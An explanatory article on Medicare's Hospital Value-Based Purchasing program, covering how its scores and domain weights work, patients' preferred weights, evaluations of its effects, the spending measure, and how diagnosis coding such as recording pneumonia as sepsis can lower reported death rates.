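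For the hospital with $50 million in base payments, moving from far worse than the median to the median on heart attack deaths is worth 1 point out of 10 on one of six measures, or about $15,000 a year. Moving from the median to the benchmark is worth another $133,000. The program pays much more for going from average to excellent than for going from terrible to average, unless the terrible hospital improves fast enough to earn improvement points. This is defensible if death rates at small hospitals are mostly luck, but a very bad result can score almost the same as a mediocre one.

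### Consistency points

Patient experience has an extra rule that the other domains lack. Of its 100 points, 80 come from the individual topics, and the other 20 depend only on the hospital's weakest topic. CMS calls these consistency points. They use a third national standard, the floor, which is the lowest rate of any hospital in the baseline year. For each topic, CMS works out how far the hospital has come from the floor to the threshold:

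Topic fraction = (rate − floor) ÷ (threshold − floor)

Consistency points = 20 × (lowest topic fraction) − 0.5, rounded

A hospital that reaches the median on every topic gets all 20.

Here is a full domain score for an invented hospital, using the fiscal year 2027 standards. Its rates are the same as in its baseline year, so it earns no improvement points:

| Topic | Threshold | Benchmark | Hospital | Points |
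| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Communication with nurses | 77.32% | 86.30% | 81% | 4 |
| Communication with doctors | 77.53% | 86.29% | 80% | 3 |
| Communication about medicines | 58.08% | 70.11% | 60% | 2 |
| Cleanliness and quietness | 63.37% | 77.73% | 55% | 0 |
| Discharge information | 86.02% | 91.48% | 88% | 4 |
| Overall rating | 68.79% | 83.97% | 72% | 2 |

The points add up to 15 out of 60. To keep the topics worth 80 points, CMS multiplies the sum by 8/6, which gives 20. The hospital's weakest topic is cleanliness and quietness, where the floor is 38.41%. The fraction is (55 − 38.41) ÷ (63.37 − 38.41) = 0.66, which earns 13 consistency points. The hospital's patient experience score is therefore 20 + 13 = 33 out of 100, even though it beats the median on five of the six topics. That adds 8.25 points to its Total Performance Score.

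Suppose the hospital can afford only one project. Because of the consistency rule, it gains more by fixing its worst problem first. Bringing cleanliness and quietness up to the median earns 3 improvement points and the full 20 consistency points, which raises its domain score to 44. Bringing communication with nurses up to the benchmark, matching the best tenth of hospitals, raises the score only to 41.

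This is a mild form of a gate. It limits how far strong survey topics can make up for weak ones, and the points fall gradually as the weakest topic gets worse, rather than all at once at a cutoff. A noisy ward, for example, can lower a hospital's survey score by up to 20 points. CMS has no such rule between domains, so a high death rate does not lower the survey score.

The rule also raises the typical score. A hospital at exactly the median on every topic gets 28 out of 100 for patient experience, 20 of them for consistency. A hospital at exactly the median on every clinical outcome gets 10. That doesn't by itself give the survey more influence over how hospitals rank, since nearly all of them receive the bonus, but many will earn more of their points from the survey than from death rates.

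### The weights since 2013

CMS sets the domain weights in its annual rules:

| Fiscal year | Patient experience | Clinical outcomes | Safety | Clinical process | Efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | 30% | none | none | 70% | none |
| 2014 | 30% | 25% | none | 45% | none |
| 2015 | 30% | 30%, including safety | in outcomes | 20% | 20% |
| 2016 | 25% | 40%, including safety | in outcomes | 10% | 25% |
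| 2017 | 25% | 25% | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| 2018 to 2021 | 25% | 25% | 25% | none | 25% |
| 2022 and 2023 | no score | no score | no score | no score | no score |
| 2024 to 2028 | 25% | 25% | 25% | none | 25% |

"Clinical process" means whether staff took recommended steps, such as giving the right antibiotic. In 2022 and 2023, because of the pandemic, CMS gave hospitals no Total Performance Score and returned the full amount it had withheld from each.

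CMS has reduced the weight of patient experience once, from 30% to 25% in fiscal year 2016. It did not change the weights in its final rule for fiscal year 2027, released on July 31, 2026. The main program change in HFMA's summary of the rule affects five mortality measures, starting in fiscal year 2032.

In its first year, the program paired the patient experience survey with process measures alone. It began scoring outcomes in fiscal year 2014, when it added deaths.

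In the 2011 rule that created the program, CMS wrote that the weights should shift over time toward outcomes, patient experience and how well patients can function. Outcomes did gain weight, and CMS dropped the process measures. One reason to drop them was that many hospitals already did nearly everything they measured. Jha and colleagues had found this for heart attack care, even at the hospitals that patients rated lowest. The regulation now allows CMS to remove a measure when results are so high and so similar that they no longer distinguish hospitals. CMS added the spending measure because Congress required one.

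These reasons explain the fall in process measures better than the cut to patient experience. CMS presented the fiscal year 2016 weights as a move toward outcomes and efficiency. That year outcomes gained 10 points and efficiency gained 5, while process lost 10 and patient experience lost 5. CMS could have taken all 15 points from process, which had 20, but that would have left process with only 5.

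In 2018, CMS proposed dropping the safety domain, because a separate penalty program already covered the same infections, and giving clinical outcomes 50% of the score. Patient experience would have stayed at 25%. Hospitals and patient groups objected to losing the safety measures, and CMS kept all four domains at equal weight.

Scoring outcomes and safety separately affects whether a hospital can raise its composite by giving worse care. The hospital described earlier gains 12 points on patient experience this way and loses 8 on clinical results. Under the fiscal year 2015 weights, with both at 30%, its composite would rise by 1.2 points. Under the 2016 weights it would fall by 0.2 (12 × 0.25 − 8 × 0.40). Since 2018, patient experience, clinical outcomes and safety have each had a weight of 25%, so the effect depends on where the harm falls. The composite falls by 1 point if the worse care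 lowers both clinical outcomes and safety by 8, but rises by 1 if it lowers only one of them.

The content of the survey domain has changed more than its weight. In fiscal year 2018, questions about the transition to care at home replaced the pain questions (CMS, 2018). The number of topics later fell from eight to six because CMS revised the survey for patients discharged from January 2025, and it must publish a measure for at least a year before the measure can affect payment. Staff responsiveness is left out until fiscal year 2030, so until then slow responses to patients who ask for help will not directly reduce a hospital's payment, though they may well lower its overall rating.

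For fiscal year 2030, CMS will bring back a revised responsiveness topic and add care coordination and how restful the hospital is, for a total of nine topics. It will also combine cleanliness and whether staff told patients which symptoms to look out for into a single topic. Each topic was worth up to 2.5 points of the Total Performance Score when there were eight, and is worth up to 3.3 now that there are six. With nine, each will be worth up to about 2.2 if CMS keeps 80 points for the topics together.

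### How a good survey makes up for poor outcomes

Equal weights allow full compensation between domains. One point on the survey makes up for one point on clinical outcomes, however low the outcomes are. Take two invented hospitals:

| Domain | Hospital A | Hospital B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient experience | 70 | 10 |
| Clinical outcomes | 30 | 70 |
| Safety | 40 | 60 |
| Efficiency | 20 | 20 |
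| Total with equal weights | 40 | 40 |

Patients prefer Hospital A but are more likely to survive at Hospital B. Both score 40, so Medicare rewards them equally, with a net gain of 0.83% at the estimated slope. Hospital B's managers could raise its score as much with 10 more points on the survey as with 10 more points on mortality, and the survey points might well be cheaper to get.

CMS weights patient experience and clinical outcomes equally by convention. Whether that is wrong depends on how much patient experience is worth compared with survival, which CMS has never claimed to have measured. Trenaman, Harrison and Hoch (2023) asked people on Medicare about this in *Medicare Beneficiaries' Perspectives on the Quality of Hospital Care*.

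### The weights Medicare patients chose

Trenaman and colleagues ran an online survey in March 2022. They invited 1,835 people with Medicare from a national panel recruited by randomly selecting postal addresses, and 1,025 (56%) completed it. They oversampled Black, Asian and Hispanic people, then weighted the answers to match the Medicare population.

The weights come from a discrete choice experiment, a method for inferring what people value from their choices. Each person saw pairs of imaginary hospitals and picked the one they would go to. The hospitals differed in their rating of one to five stars on each of the four domains, their distance from home, and their cost to the patient. Each person made two practice choices and nine scored ones, then repeated one as a check. The survey then asked people to rank the features by importance, but the researchers based the weights on the choices.

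From the choices the researchers estimated how much each star rating added to or took away from a hospital's appeal. The weight of a domain is the gap in appeal between one star and five stars, as a share of the gaps for all four domains:

| Domain | One star | Five stars | Gap | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical outcomes | −1.89 | 1.36 | 3.25 | 49% |
| Safety | −0.88 | 0.58 | 1.46 | 22% |
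| Patient experience | −0.75 | 0.65 | 1.40 | 21% |
| Medicare spending per patient | −0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 8% |

(The rounded gaps give 7% for spending. The published 8% makes the weights add up to 100.)

With these weights Hospital A scores 39.8 and Hospital B scores 51.2:

- Hospital A: 0.49 × 30 + 0.22 × 40 + 0.21 × 70 + 0.08 × 20 = 39.8
- Hospital B: 0.49 × 70 + 0.22 × 60 + 0.21 × 10 + 0.08 × 20 = 51.2

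Hospital A's total score hardly changes, because its strong survey score keeps most of its value and its outcomes were not much worse than its total. Hospital B gains 11 points. A hospital could still use survey points to make up for weak outcomes, but it would now need more of them, 2.3 for each outcomes point. If the slope stayed the same, Hospital B's net bonus would nearly double, from 0.83% to 1.63% of base payments. CMS would recalculate the slope, however, so the exact figure would differ.

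Patients would give patient experience a weight of 21%, close to the 25% that CMS gives it now. They disagree with CMS mostly about the other domains, and would roughly double the weight of clinical outcomes and cut the weight of spending by two-thirds. These results give some support to the view that Medicare underpays for keeping patients alive, but little to the view that it overpays for patient experience.

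There are two reasons not to copy the weights directly into the formula. First, the respondents were choosing a hospital for themselves, and patients have little reason to care what Medicare spends on their stay. The 8% weight on spending therefore reflects the fact that Medicare pays the bill more than it reflects whether spending matters. Second, the weights depend on the scale people saw. The gap between one star and five stars on clinical outcomes sounds like the difference between a dangerous hospital and an excellent one, while the payment formula mostly rewards the much smaller difference between the median hospital and the best tenth. A weight that is right for the first range may be too high for the second.

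The answers seem to reflect real preferences. About 85% of respondents made the same choice when the question was repeated. The weights barely changed when the researchers excluded those who chose differently, or when they kept only the 88% who said they had understood the task.

Trenaman and colleagues then applied the weights to the fiscal year 2019 domain scores of 2,752 hospitals. Nearly $86 million would have shifted between hospitals, about 5% of the money that CMS withheld from them. Payments would have fallen by an average of $47,000 at 1,830 hospitals and risen by an average of $93,000 at 922. Large urban hospitals would have been the most likely to gain. Of the hospitals that gained, 30.5% were in the largest size group (around 400 beds or more), compared with 8.9% of those that lost. Hospitals with fewer than 100 beds made up 8.3% of those that gained and 36.7% of those that lost.

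The researchers warn that using patients' weights could therefore widen disparities, but their figures are mixed. Hospitals that treat the highest share of low-income patients made up 32.2% of those that gained and 22.7% of those that lost, so the change would have favored many hospitals that serve poor people in cities at the expense of small rural ones. The calculation also holds every hospital's scores fixed. Hospitals might have put more effort into outcomes if they had known outcomes counted for half the score, and a simulation on old scores can't measure that effect.

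## Hospital Value-Based Purchasing: what it rewarded and what changed

It is hard to tell whether Medicare improved care by paying hospitals according to their Total Performance Score, because almost every general hospital in the country joined at once and patients' ratings were already rising. In a simple before-and-after comparison, gains that hospitals were making anyway would look like effects of the program.

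Most researchers have therefore used difference-in-differences. They measure how much hospitals in the program changed and subtract how much hospitals outside it changed over the same years. If patient ratings rose 3 points inside the program and 2 points outside it, the estimated effect is 1 point. The method works only if, without the program, both groups would have changed by the same amount, and there are few outside hospitals to choose from.

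### Hospitals inside and outside the program

Andrew Ryan, a health policy researcher at the University of Michigan, led the best-known evaluation, which appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in June 2017. His team studied the program's first four years. For comparison they used critical access hospitals, the small rural hospitals that Medicare pays in a different way, and matched the two groups on their performance before the program. The estimates for patient experience and clinical process are in standard deviations, and those for deaths within 30 days are in percentage points:

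| Measure | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical process | +0.079 | −0.140 to 0.299 |
| Patient experience | −0.092 | −0.307 to 0.122 |
| Heart attack deaths | −0.282 | −1.715 to 1.152 |
| Heart failure deaths | −0.212 | −0.532 to 0.108 |
| Pneumonia deaths | −0.431 | −0.714 to −0.148 |

Only the pneumonia result is clearly different from zero, at about four fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. In the University of Michigan's *Hospital value-based purchasing program falls short of goals*, Ryan concludes that the program "offered little patient benefit over four years".

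The heart attack estimate is almost useless because its interval runs from a fall of 1.7 points to a rise of 1.2. Few small rural hospitals treat enough heart attacks to have a reliable death rate, and one of the team's comparison groups had only 31 hospitals. The patient experience estimate is more informative, since it rules out a gain of more than about an eighth of a standard deviation.

The pneumonia result is unlikely to be pure luck, because it is about three standard errors from zero, which would be rare even with five outcomes to test. But it might reflect a change in how hospitals recorded diagnoses rather than better care. A hospital can lower its pneumonia death rate by recording its sickest pneumonia patients under another diagnosis, such as sepsis, and the program gave participating hospitals a reason to do this that the comparison hospitals didn't have.

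In the same journal that October, Long, Poyer and colleagues (2017) argued in *Hospital Quality and Hospital Value-Based Purchasing* that using critical access hospitals as the comparison group made the analysis invalid. Banerjee, McCormick and colleagues (2019) give reasons for a similar worry in *Association between degree of exposure to the Hospital Value Based Purchasing Program*. These hospitals have 25 beds or fewer and may operate quite differently. They also don't have to report their results, so the ones that do may be unusual.

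A fixed difference between the groups does not bias the estimate, because the method subtracts it, but a difference in their trends would. If small rural hospitals had been improving faster than other hospitals for reasons unrelated to the program, the program could look ineffective even if it had helped.

For the patient survey, at least, there is a check on this. Papanicolas, Figueroa and colleagues (2017), in *Patient hospital experience improved modestly*, compared 3,033 hospitals in the program with 419 outside it, of which 379 were critical access hospitals and 40 were in Maryland. They tracked the share of patients who gave an overall rating of 9 or 10:

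| Hospitals | Yearly gain, 2008 to 2011 | Yearly gain, 2011 to 2014 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the program | 1.51 points | 0.56 points |
| Outside the program | 1.28 points | 0.47 points |

The two groups had similar trends before payment began. Afterwards both slowed, the program hospitals by 0.14 points a year more, a difference well within chance. Because both groups slowed, a shared cause is more likely than payment having discouraged hospitals. CMS began publishing survey scores in 2008, and hospitals may have made the easy improvements in the first few years.

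Papanicolas and colleagues also looked at whether patients would recommend the hospital, a survey question that CMS publishes but doesn't pay for. Improvement slowed on both this question and the overall rating, though one might expect the overall rating to improve more if the money mattered. The two groups of hospitals diverged only on cleanliness, where the program hospitals did worse by 0.41 points a year. Matching program hospitals more closely to the outside ones on size, ownership, teaching status and location did not change the result.

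The quarter of hospitals with the lowest ratings in 2008 gained 10 points by 2014, against 1.3 points for the quarter with the highest. Part of the lowest quarter's gain is regression to the mean, because a hospital that scores very badly in one year has often had bad luck as well as bad care, and the luck doesn't usually last. Most of the gain came before payment began, and the lowest quarter did not improve significantly faster than hospitals outside the program.

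In the 2008 scores, the top quarter of hospitals averaged 77.0% and the bottom quarter 51.7%, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 10 points. If the overall rating is typical of the survey, this means Ryan's interval rules out an improvement of much more than 1 point in the share of patients giving the best answer.

### Comparisons within the program

Banerjee and colleagues compared only hospitals inside the program, splitting 1,902 of them by the share of bed days that Medicare patients accounted for. That share averaged 61% in the high group (540 hospitals) and 41% in the low group (1,362 hospitals). The program adjusts only Medicare payments, so a hospital with more Medicare patients has more money at stake. If the incentive works, deaths should fall more in the high group.

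Between 2009 and 2016, heart attack death rates fell by about the same amount in both groups, and death rates for heart failure and pneumonia rose slightly in both. After adjustment, the high group did worse by 0.03 points for heart attack, 0.04 for heart failure and 0.11 for pneumonia, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

This design also has a weakness, because both groups were in the program. If the effect is proportional to a hospital's Medicare share, the gap between 61% and 41% captures only about a third of the program's full effect on a high-share hospital, so the estimates and their margins of error have to be tripled. For heart attacks, the interval (−0.13 to 0.19 before tripling) would still allow a true fall in deaths of about 0.4 points. For pneumonia (−0.04 to 0.27 before tripling), it would allow a fall of only about 0.1, well short of the 0.43 in Ryan's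 study. So either the pneumonia improvement isn't real, or hospitals respond to the existence of a payment rather than to its size.

The longest follow-up, *Association of the Medicare Value-Based Purchasing Program With Changes in Patient Care*, covers 2,266 hospitals from 2008 to 2019. Of these, 549 were safety-net hospitals, which treat large numbers of poor patients and tend to get lower survey scores. Before the program, the share of patients giving a 9 or 10 rose by 1.84% a year in both groups. Afterwards it rose by 0.49% a year at safety-net hospitals and 0.42% at the others, and the adjusted difference of 0.07% was indistinguishable from zero. Payment therefore didn't close the gap between safety-net and other hospitals, and the slowdown Papanicolas and colleagues found did not reverse in the following five years. The study can't show whether payment helped hospitals in general, because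 every hospital in it was in the program.

Congress also asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs, for an official assessment. GAO's *Hospital Value-Based Purchasing* (2015) compared trends in the measures that CMS paid for with trends in measures it only collected, using median scores from about 3,000 hospitals from 2005 to 2014. It found no apparent shift in the paid measures when the program began. The unpaid measures showed no apparent shift either, except for three readmission rates, which belong to Medicare's separate readmissions penalty.

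GAO also interviewed 20 officials at eight hospitals that had received a relatively large penalty in the first year. Half of the hospitals later earned a bonus. Officials said the program reinforced work they were already doing but didn't lead to major changes of focus. Eight hospitals can't represent 3,000, but hospitals with large penalties might have been expected to react most strongly.

These evaluations cover the program's early years better than its current form, because Ryan's team, Papanicolas and colleagues, and GAO all studied versions in which process measures still counted toward the score.

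### Hospitals with more to gain

Edward Norton, a health economist at the University of Michigan, and his colleagues found signs that hospitals do respond to the program's incentives. They started from the fact that the same improvement earns very different amounts at different hospitals. A hospital that already has the maximum 10 points on a measure earns nothing by improving further, while one in the middle of the range may earn a lot.

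In *Moneyball in Medicare*, Norton, Li and colleagues (2016) calculated this marginal payment for 2,972 hospitals on every measure. They moved each hospital up one decile from its actual score on a measure, meaning past a tenth of the other hospitals, and calculated the extra points, the change in the Total Performance Score, the new bonus percentage and the dollars gained. They then tested whether hospitals with more to gain on a measure in fiscal year 2015 improved more on it by fiscal year 2016.

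On seven of the 18 measures tested, hospitals improved more when improvement would add more to their Total Performance Score. The seven included heart attack survival and four patient survey measures: communication with doctors, pain management, discharge information and the overall rating. When a one-decile gain in the overall rating would add one more point to one hospital's score than to another's, the first hospital's rating rose by 0.66 percentage points more.

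On seven of the 18 measures, hospitals with more money to gain from improving did improve more, which is far more measures than chance would produce. On two measures, the relationship was reversed. Hospitals with more to gain from better communication with nurses improved less on it, and hospitals with more to gain from lower spending ended up with slightly higher spending. The other nine measures showed no clear relationship, so the results give only mixed support to the theory that hospitals respond to financial incentives.

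Norton, Lawton and Li (2020), in *Moneyball in Medicare*, extended the analysis to fiscal years 2015 to 2018, with 2,674 hospitals and four measures. They allowed for two kinds of response, a jump when a hospital has anything at all to gain and a further rise with each dollar. These are the results for hospitals outside the safety net:

| Measure | Hospitals with something to gain | Extra yearly change if anything to gain | Further change per $10,000 |
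| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart attack survival | 64% | +0.27 points | +0.04 points |
| Heart failure survival | 94% | +0.33 points | none |
| Pneumonia survival | 91% | none | +0.08 points |
| Medicare spending | 98% | −1.7% of median spending | none |

The results for heart attack survival fit the theory best. A hospital that could earn $20,000 for a one-decile gain improved by about 0.35 points a year more than a hospital with nothing to gain (0.27 plus twice 0.04). For heart failure and spending, having something to gain was associated with improvement, but the amount made no difference. Norton and colleagues conclude that even small incentives work, and that CMS should make sure nearly every hospital has one. More than 30% of hospitals had nothing to gain from better heart attack survival.

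### Whether both findings can be true

The two sets of results don't directly contradict each other, because Ryan's team estimated the average effect of being in the program, while Norton and colleagues compared hospitals inside it. If a third of hospitals have no reason to improve heart attack care, the average effect is smaller than the effect on the rest.

The studies' heart attack results are compatible. In a simpler version of their model, Norton and colleagues found that hospitals with something to gain improved by 0.34 points a year more than the rest. Averaged over all hospitals, that is about 0.2 points a year (64% of 0.34). Ryan's heart attack estimate was so imprecise that it could have missed an effect of this size even if it built up over four years. Banerjee and colleagues would also have missed it if hospitals respond mainly to having something to gain, because most hospitals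 in both of their groups had something to gain.

The heart failure results are harder to reconcile. The same calculation gives an average gain of 0.3 points a year (94% of 0.32), or about 1.2 points over four years if the gains accumulate, but the largest fall in deaths within Ryan's interval is 0.5 points. Heart failure death rates were also rising in the hospitals that Banerjee and colleagues followed. Something other than payment probably explains part of the gap between hospitals with and without an incentive.

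Regression to the mean could make hospitals appear to respond to the incentive. For example, two hospitals might both have a normal survival rate of 86% for heart attack patients. One has a lucky year and reaches 88%, which earns the maximum score and leaves it with nothing to gain from improving. The other has an unlucky year at 84% and has a lot to gain. The next year both return to 86%. The hospital with the incentive has improved by 2 points and the one without has declined by 2, although neither did anything differently.

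In fiscal year 2015, heart attack survival averaged 86.8% at hospitals with nothing to gain and 84.3% at those with the most to gain. The 73 hospitals with nothing to gain on spending already averaged 85% of the median and could hardly have gone lower.

Norton and colleagues' 2020 paper adjusts for each hospital's starting performance, which their 2016 paper did not. This should remove some of the problem, but the adjustment assumes a straight-line relationship, and the hospitals with nothing to gain sit mostly at one end of the range, where a straight line may fit badly. They also found that the hospitals with the worst results in 2015 improved the most afterwards, which either a good incentive or luck would produce.

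The timing also casts doubt on whether changes from one year's score to the next were responses to the first score. CMS told hospitals their fiscal year 2015 results in October 2014, but fiscal year 2016 scores mostly reflected care in the year that ended in September 2014.

Norton and colleagues argue that hospitals could have estimated their position in advance, since CMS sets the standards early and a hospital's incentive is often similar from one year to the next. If hospitals were instead reacting to their published scores, the effect should appear two or three years later, but in the 2020 paper the coefficients for those longer gaps are unstable and sometimes change sign.

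The studies of marginal payments make it plausible, but don't establish, that some hospitals focused on some measures. They don't give a good reason to doubt Ryan's main conclusion that the program had little effect on average.

### Were the payments too small or the score too complicated?

Justin Dimick, the Michigan surgeon and senior author of Ryan's study, blamed measures that he thought were too complex for clinicians to act on and incentives that were probably too small to get hospital leaders' attention. Papanicolas and colleagues also suggest that the rewards were too small, especially when divided among eight survey topics.

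The financial incentives were small. GAO found that most hospitals gained or lost less than 0.5% of the relevant Medicare payments in each of the first three years. Norton and colleagues (2016) calculated that moving up one decile on a single survey topic was worth less than $5,000 a year to the median hospital, which would not pay for a part-time nurse. A program to improve nursing would probably raise scores on several topics at once, so its return would be higher, but it would still have to be cheap to pay for itself.

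The financial penalty for a death was also low. Norton and colleagues used detailed records from Michigan to estimate how much one more death would have cost each hospital. It would have cost nothing at 17 of 50 hospitals for heart attack patients, 33 of 73 for heart failure, and 25 of 75 for pneumonia. At the other hospitals, the loss ranged up to about $45,000. Hospitals have better reasons than this to keep patients alive, and a few thousand dollars was unlikely to make their staff try harder.

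The readmissions program, with a maximum penalty of 3%, is the usual example of larger penalties working better. Ryan cites it as a success, and GAO saw readmission trends change around the time it began. But the gain Ryan mentions was modest, about 2,400 readmissions avoided out of nearly 275,000, or under 1%. Unlike value-based purchasing, the program also has larger sums at stake, only one kind of outcome and no bonuses, so its results can't show which of these differences led to the gain.

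The evidence on Medicare's penalty for hospital-acquired harm is discouraging. *Evaluation of hospital-acquired conditions reduction program in surgical procedures* (Gai, 2025) compared infections after colon surgery and abdominal hysterectomy, which count toward the penalty, with infections after other operations, and found no detectable effect of the penalty. But the data end in September 2015, only a year after the penalties started.

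Khullar, Tian and Wadhera (2022) point out in *High-Performing and Low-Performing Hospitals Across Medicare Value-Based Payment Programs* that losing the full 6% of Medicare revenue at stake across the three programs is serious for a hospital with a narrow margin, though little of that 6% depends on the patient survey.

The complexity explanation is harder to test. In fiscal year 2015 the score had 26 measures, each with its own thresholds, and CMS changed the list every year. *Measurement matters* (Vsevolozhskaya, Manz and colleagues, 2021) suggests that such frequent changes helped break the link between penalties and quality in the program for hospital-acquired harm. A hospital that can't predict which improvements will raise its payments has no particular financial reason to choose one over another.

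If Norton and colleagues are right that hospitals improve most where they have something to gain, hospitals must be working out where the money is, so the score can't be too complicated for them. If the result is due to chance, complexity could still be the explanation. GAO's interviews fit the second reading a little better, because officials did not describe choosing projects by their expected bonus.

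The two explanations call for different reforms. If the payments are too small, CMS could withhold more than 2%, but this would also increase the reward for gaming the score. If the score is too complicated, CMS could use fewer measures, but this would leave more kinds of care unmeasured. A third possibility is that hospitals were already improving where they knew how, because their scores were public and their staff cared about the results. In that case, neither reform would add much.

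### The spending measure

The program most clearly affected which hospitals got the money, and the largest change in that distribution came in fiscal year 2015, when CMS added a measure of Medicare spending per beneficiary. It covers everything Medicare pays for a patient from three days before admission to 30 days after discharge, including nursing homes, home care and readmissions. CMS divides a hospital's average by the national median, so 1.00 is typical and lower is better.

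Anup Das and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the bonuses of 2,679 hospitals before and after the change. University of Michigan's *New Medicare incentive rewards some hospitals whose quality doesn’t measure up* summarizes the results:

| Hospitals | Share with a bonus, fiscal year 2014 | Share with a bonus, fiscal year 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low spending | 38% | 100% |
| Medium spending | 45% | 63% |
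| High spending | 47% | 35% |
| Low quality | 0% | 17% |

All high-quality hospitals received bonuses in both years. Large hospitals became more likely to receive penalties, and so did teaching hospitals, partly because they spent more.

The 0% for low-quality hospitals in 2014 is close to true by definition, since quality made up the whole score that year. "Low quality" here means only below the median. But according to KFF Health News' *Medicare Pays Bonuses To 231 Hospitals With Lower Quality*, the 231 low-quality hospitals that won bonuses had higher death rates for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia than half of the other hospitals in the program. They were also less likely to follow recommended procedures, and their patients rated communication, responsiveness and pain control lower. Their patients cost Medicare nearly $16,000 on average, about $2,300 less than patients at other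 hospitals with bonuses.

In these cases patient experience and clinical outcomes agreed that the hospital was below average, and low spending made up for both. It is compensation from a third domain. An invented hospital shows how this worked under the 2015 rules, when CMS withheld 1.5% of payments and the break-even score was about 39:

- The hospital averages 30 out of 100 on the three quality domains, which together have a weight of 80%. That gives it 24 points.
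- If its spending score is 0, its total is 24 and it loses 0.57% of its base payments.
- If its spending score is 100, its total is 44 and it gains 0.20%.

The result is close to the 0.18% average bonus that the 231 hospitals received. The program still paid its largest bonuses, 1.40% to 1.77%, to hospitals with the highest quality and lowest spending.

Spending also had more influence than its nominal weight suggests. The 2016 calculations by Norton and colleagues come closest to measuring this. They show how many points of Total Performance Score a hospital gained on average by moving up one decile on a measure:

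| Measure | Maximum points in the total score | Average gain from one decile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicare spending | 20 | 3.06 |
| Heart attack survival | 6 | 0.75 |
| Overall patient rating | 3, plus any consistency points | 0.50 |

Most of these gaps come from the program's rules, which make spending the only measure in its domain. Relative to its maximum, a decile is worth about the same on all three. Spending's extra influence appears when whole domains are compared. The outcomes domain had a nominal weight of 30% spread over five measures, so good and bad results partly cancel out. If the five were independent and each were worth 0.75 points per decile, the domain would typically move the total by about 1.7 points (0.75 times the square root of 5). Spending, with a weight of 20%, would move it by 3.06.

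If the five outcomes were perfectly correlated, the domain would move the total by 3.75 points, slightly more than spending does. The actual figure is somewhere between the two extremes. Patient experience is probably nearer the upper end of its range, because hospitals that do well on one survey topic tend to do well on the others. So in 2015 spending may have outweighed deaths and infections but not the survey.

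The distribution of scores added to this. The average hospital got about 2 points out of 10 on spending, and the half of hospitals that spent at or above the median got no achievement points. A very low-spending hospital with the full 10 points therefore gained an advantage of about 16 points in total score over the average hospital. A perfect score on heart attack survival, where the average was above 5 out of 10, gave an advantage of less than 3 points.

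Hospitals that spend less also do little or no better on quality, so the spending score is largely separate information. *Associations between Hospital Quality Outcomes and Medicare Spending per Beneficiary* compared spending with 15 outcome measures at 4,758 facilities and found no association in most cases. Where there was an association, higher-spending hospitals sometimes had worse outcomes. If spending had tracked quality closely, adding the spending score would have changed few bonuses.

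There is still a case for counting spending, since Medicare pays the bill and a hospital that gets the same results for $2,300 less is doing something useful. Das and his colleagues objected to letting low spending fully make up for low quality. They proposed that a hospital below a minimum level of quality get no bonus, however little it spent. Other Medicare programs already have such a rule, including the one for accountable care organizations, which are groups of doctors and hospitals that share in any savings they make for Medicare.

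In 2016 CMS told KFF Health News that it would consider denying bonuses to hospitals below the national median for quality. That cutoff would have excluded all 231 hospitals. It would also have created a jump in payment at the median, but the jump would usually have been modest because the average bonus was 0.18%, or $90,000 for a hospital with $50 million in base payments. The formula for fiscal year 2027 has no such cutoff.

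## How hospitals can raise the score without better care

A minimum quality level for bonuses, such as the one Das and his colleagues proposed, protects patients only if the quality scores are accurate, and hospitals supply much of the information behind them. Medicare knows which patients died, but the hospital's billing codes determine which death rate each patient counts toward and how sick the patient seems to have been on arrival. Hospital staff also report infections. The survey is the only quality domain based on patients' own answers.

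When CMS added clinical measures to the survey, it added scores that a hospital can raise by changing its paperwork. Researchers have measured how much coding can change a death rate, and federal auditors have examined the infection reports. The main evaluations of the program did not test whether the clinical measures discouraged tricks aimed at the survey.

### Coding a pneumonia patient as sepsis

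CMS assigns a patient to a death rate by the principal diagnosis, which is the condition the hospital lists as the main reason for the stay. Severe pneumonia can lead to sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. What the doctor writes down largely determines whether such a patient counts as a pneumonia case or a sepsis case, and doctors disagree about when an infection has become sepsis. The original pneumonia measure excluded patients whose principal diagnosis was sepsis. The Total Performance Score has no sepsis death rate, so their deaths did not count toward it.

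Take an invented hospital with 200 pneumonia patients, of whom 31 die within 30 days. That is a death rate of 15.5%, the median for fiscal year 2027 according to Quality Reporting Center's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Hospital Value-Based Purchasing (VBP) Program Quick Reference Guide* (2024). The hospital then lists sepsis as the principal diagnosis for its 20 sickest patients, 7 of whom die:

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
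| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All pneumonia patients | 200 | 31 | 15.5% |
| Moved to sepsis | 20 | 7 | 35.0% |
| Left in the pneumonia measure | 180 | 24 | 13.3% |

The pneumonia death rate falls by 2.2 points, and the same 31 people have died.

Risk adjustment takes back part of this gain. In simplified form, CMS divides a hospital's deaths by the number that a statistical model expects for patients of that age and health, then multiplies by the national rate. Suppose the national rate is 15.5% and the model expected 31 deaths among the 200 patients:

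- If the model expected 7 deaths among the 20 sickest, it expects 24 among the rest. The adjusted rate is 24 ÷ 24 × 15.5% = 15.5%, and the hospital has gained nothing.
- If the model expected only 5 deaths among the 20, it expects 26 among the rest. The adjusted rate is 24 ÷ 26 × 15.5% = 14.3%.

Recoding therefore raises the score only if the recoded patients are sicker than the model estimates. Staff can identify such patients without much difficulty because they can see them, while the model uses billing records.

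Sjoding, Iwashyna and colleagues (2015), in *Gaming Hospital-Level Pneumonia 30-Day Mortality and Readmission Measures*, used 2009 Medicare records to simulate hospitals recoding pneumonia patients to sepsis or respiratory failure. When they recoded every eligible patient at 100 hospitals with pneumonia death rates above the median, 90 hospitals improved their death rate, by about 1.1 points on average, and 41 moved below the median. Real hospitals would probably gain less, since few would recode every eligible patient. Readmission rates improved at only 66 of 100 hospitals, by 0.34 points on average.

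The bonus for doing this is modest. In fiscal year 2021, the gap between the median and the benchmark for pneumonia was 3.4 percentage points, according to the Quality Reporting Center's *FY 2021 Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Guide*. With that gap, a fall from 15.5% to 14.3% raises a hospital's score from 1 point to 4 on one of six outcome measures. For a hospital with $50 million in base payments, that is worth about $44,000 a year. But Medicare generally pays more for a sepsis stay than for a pneumonia stay, so hospitals have a reason to prefer the sepsis code regardless of the score.

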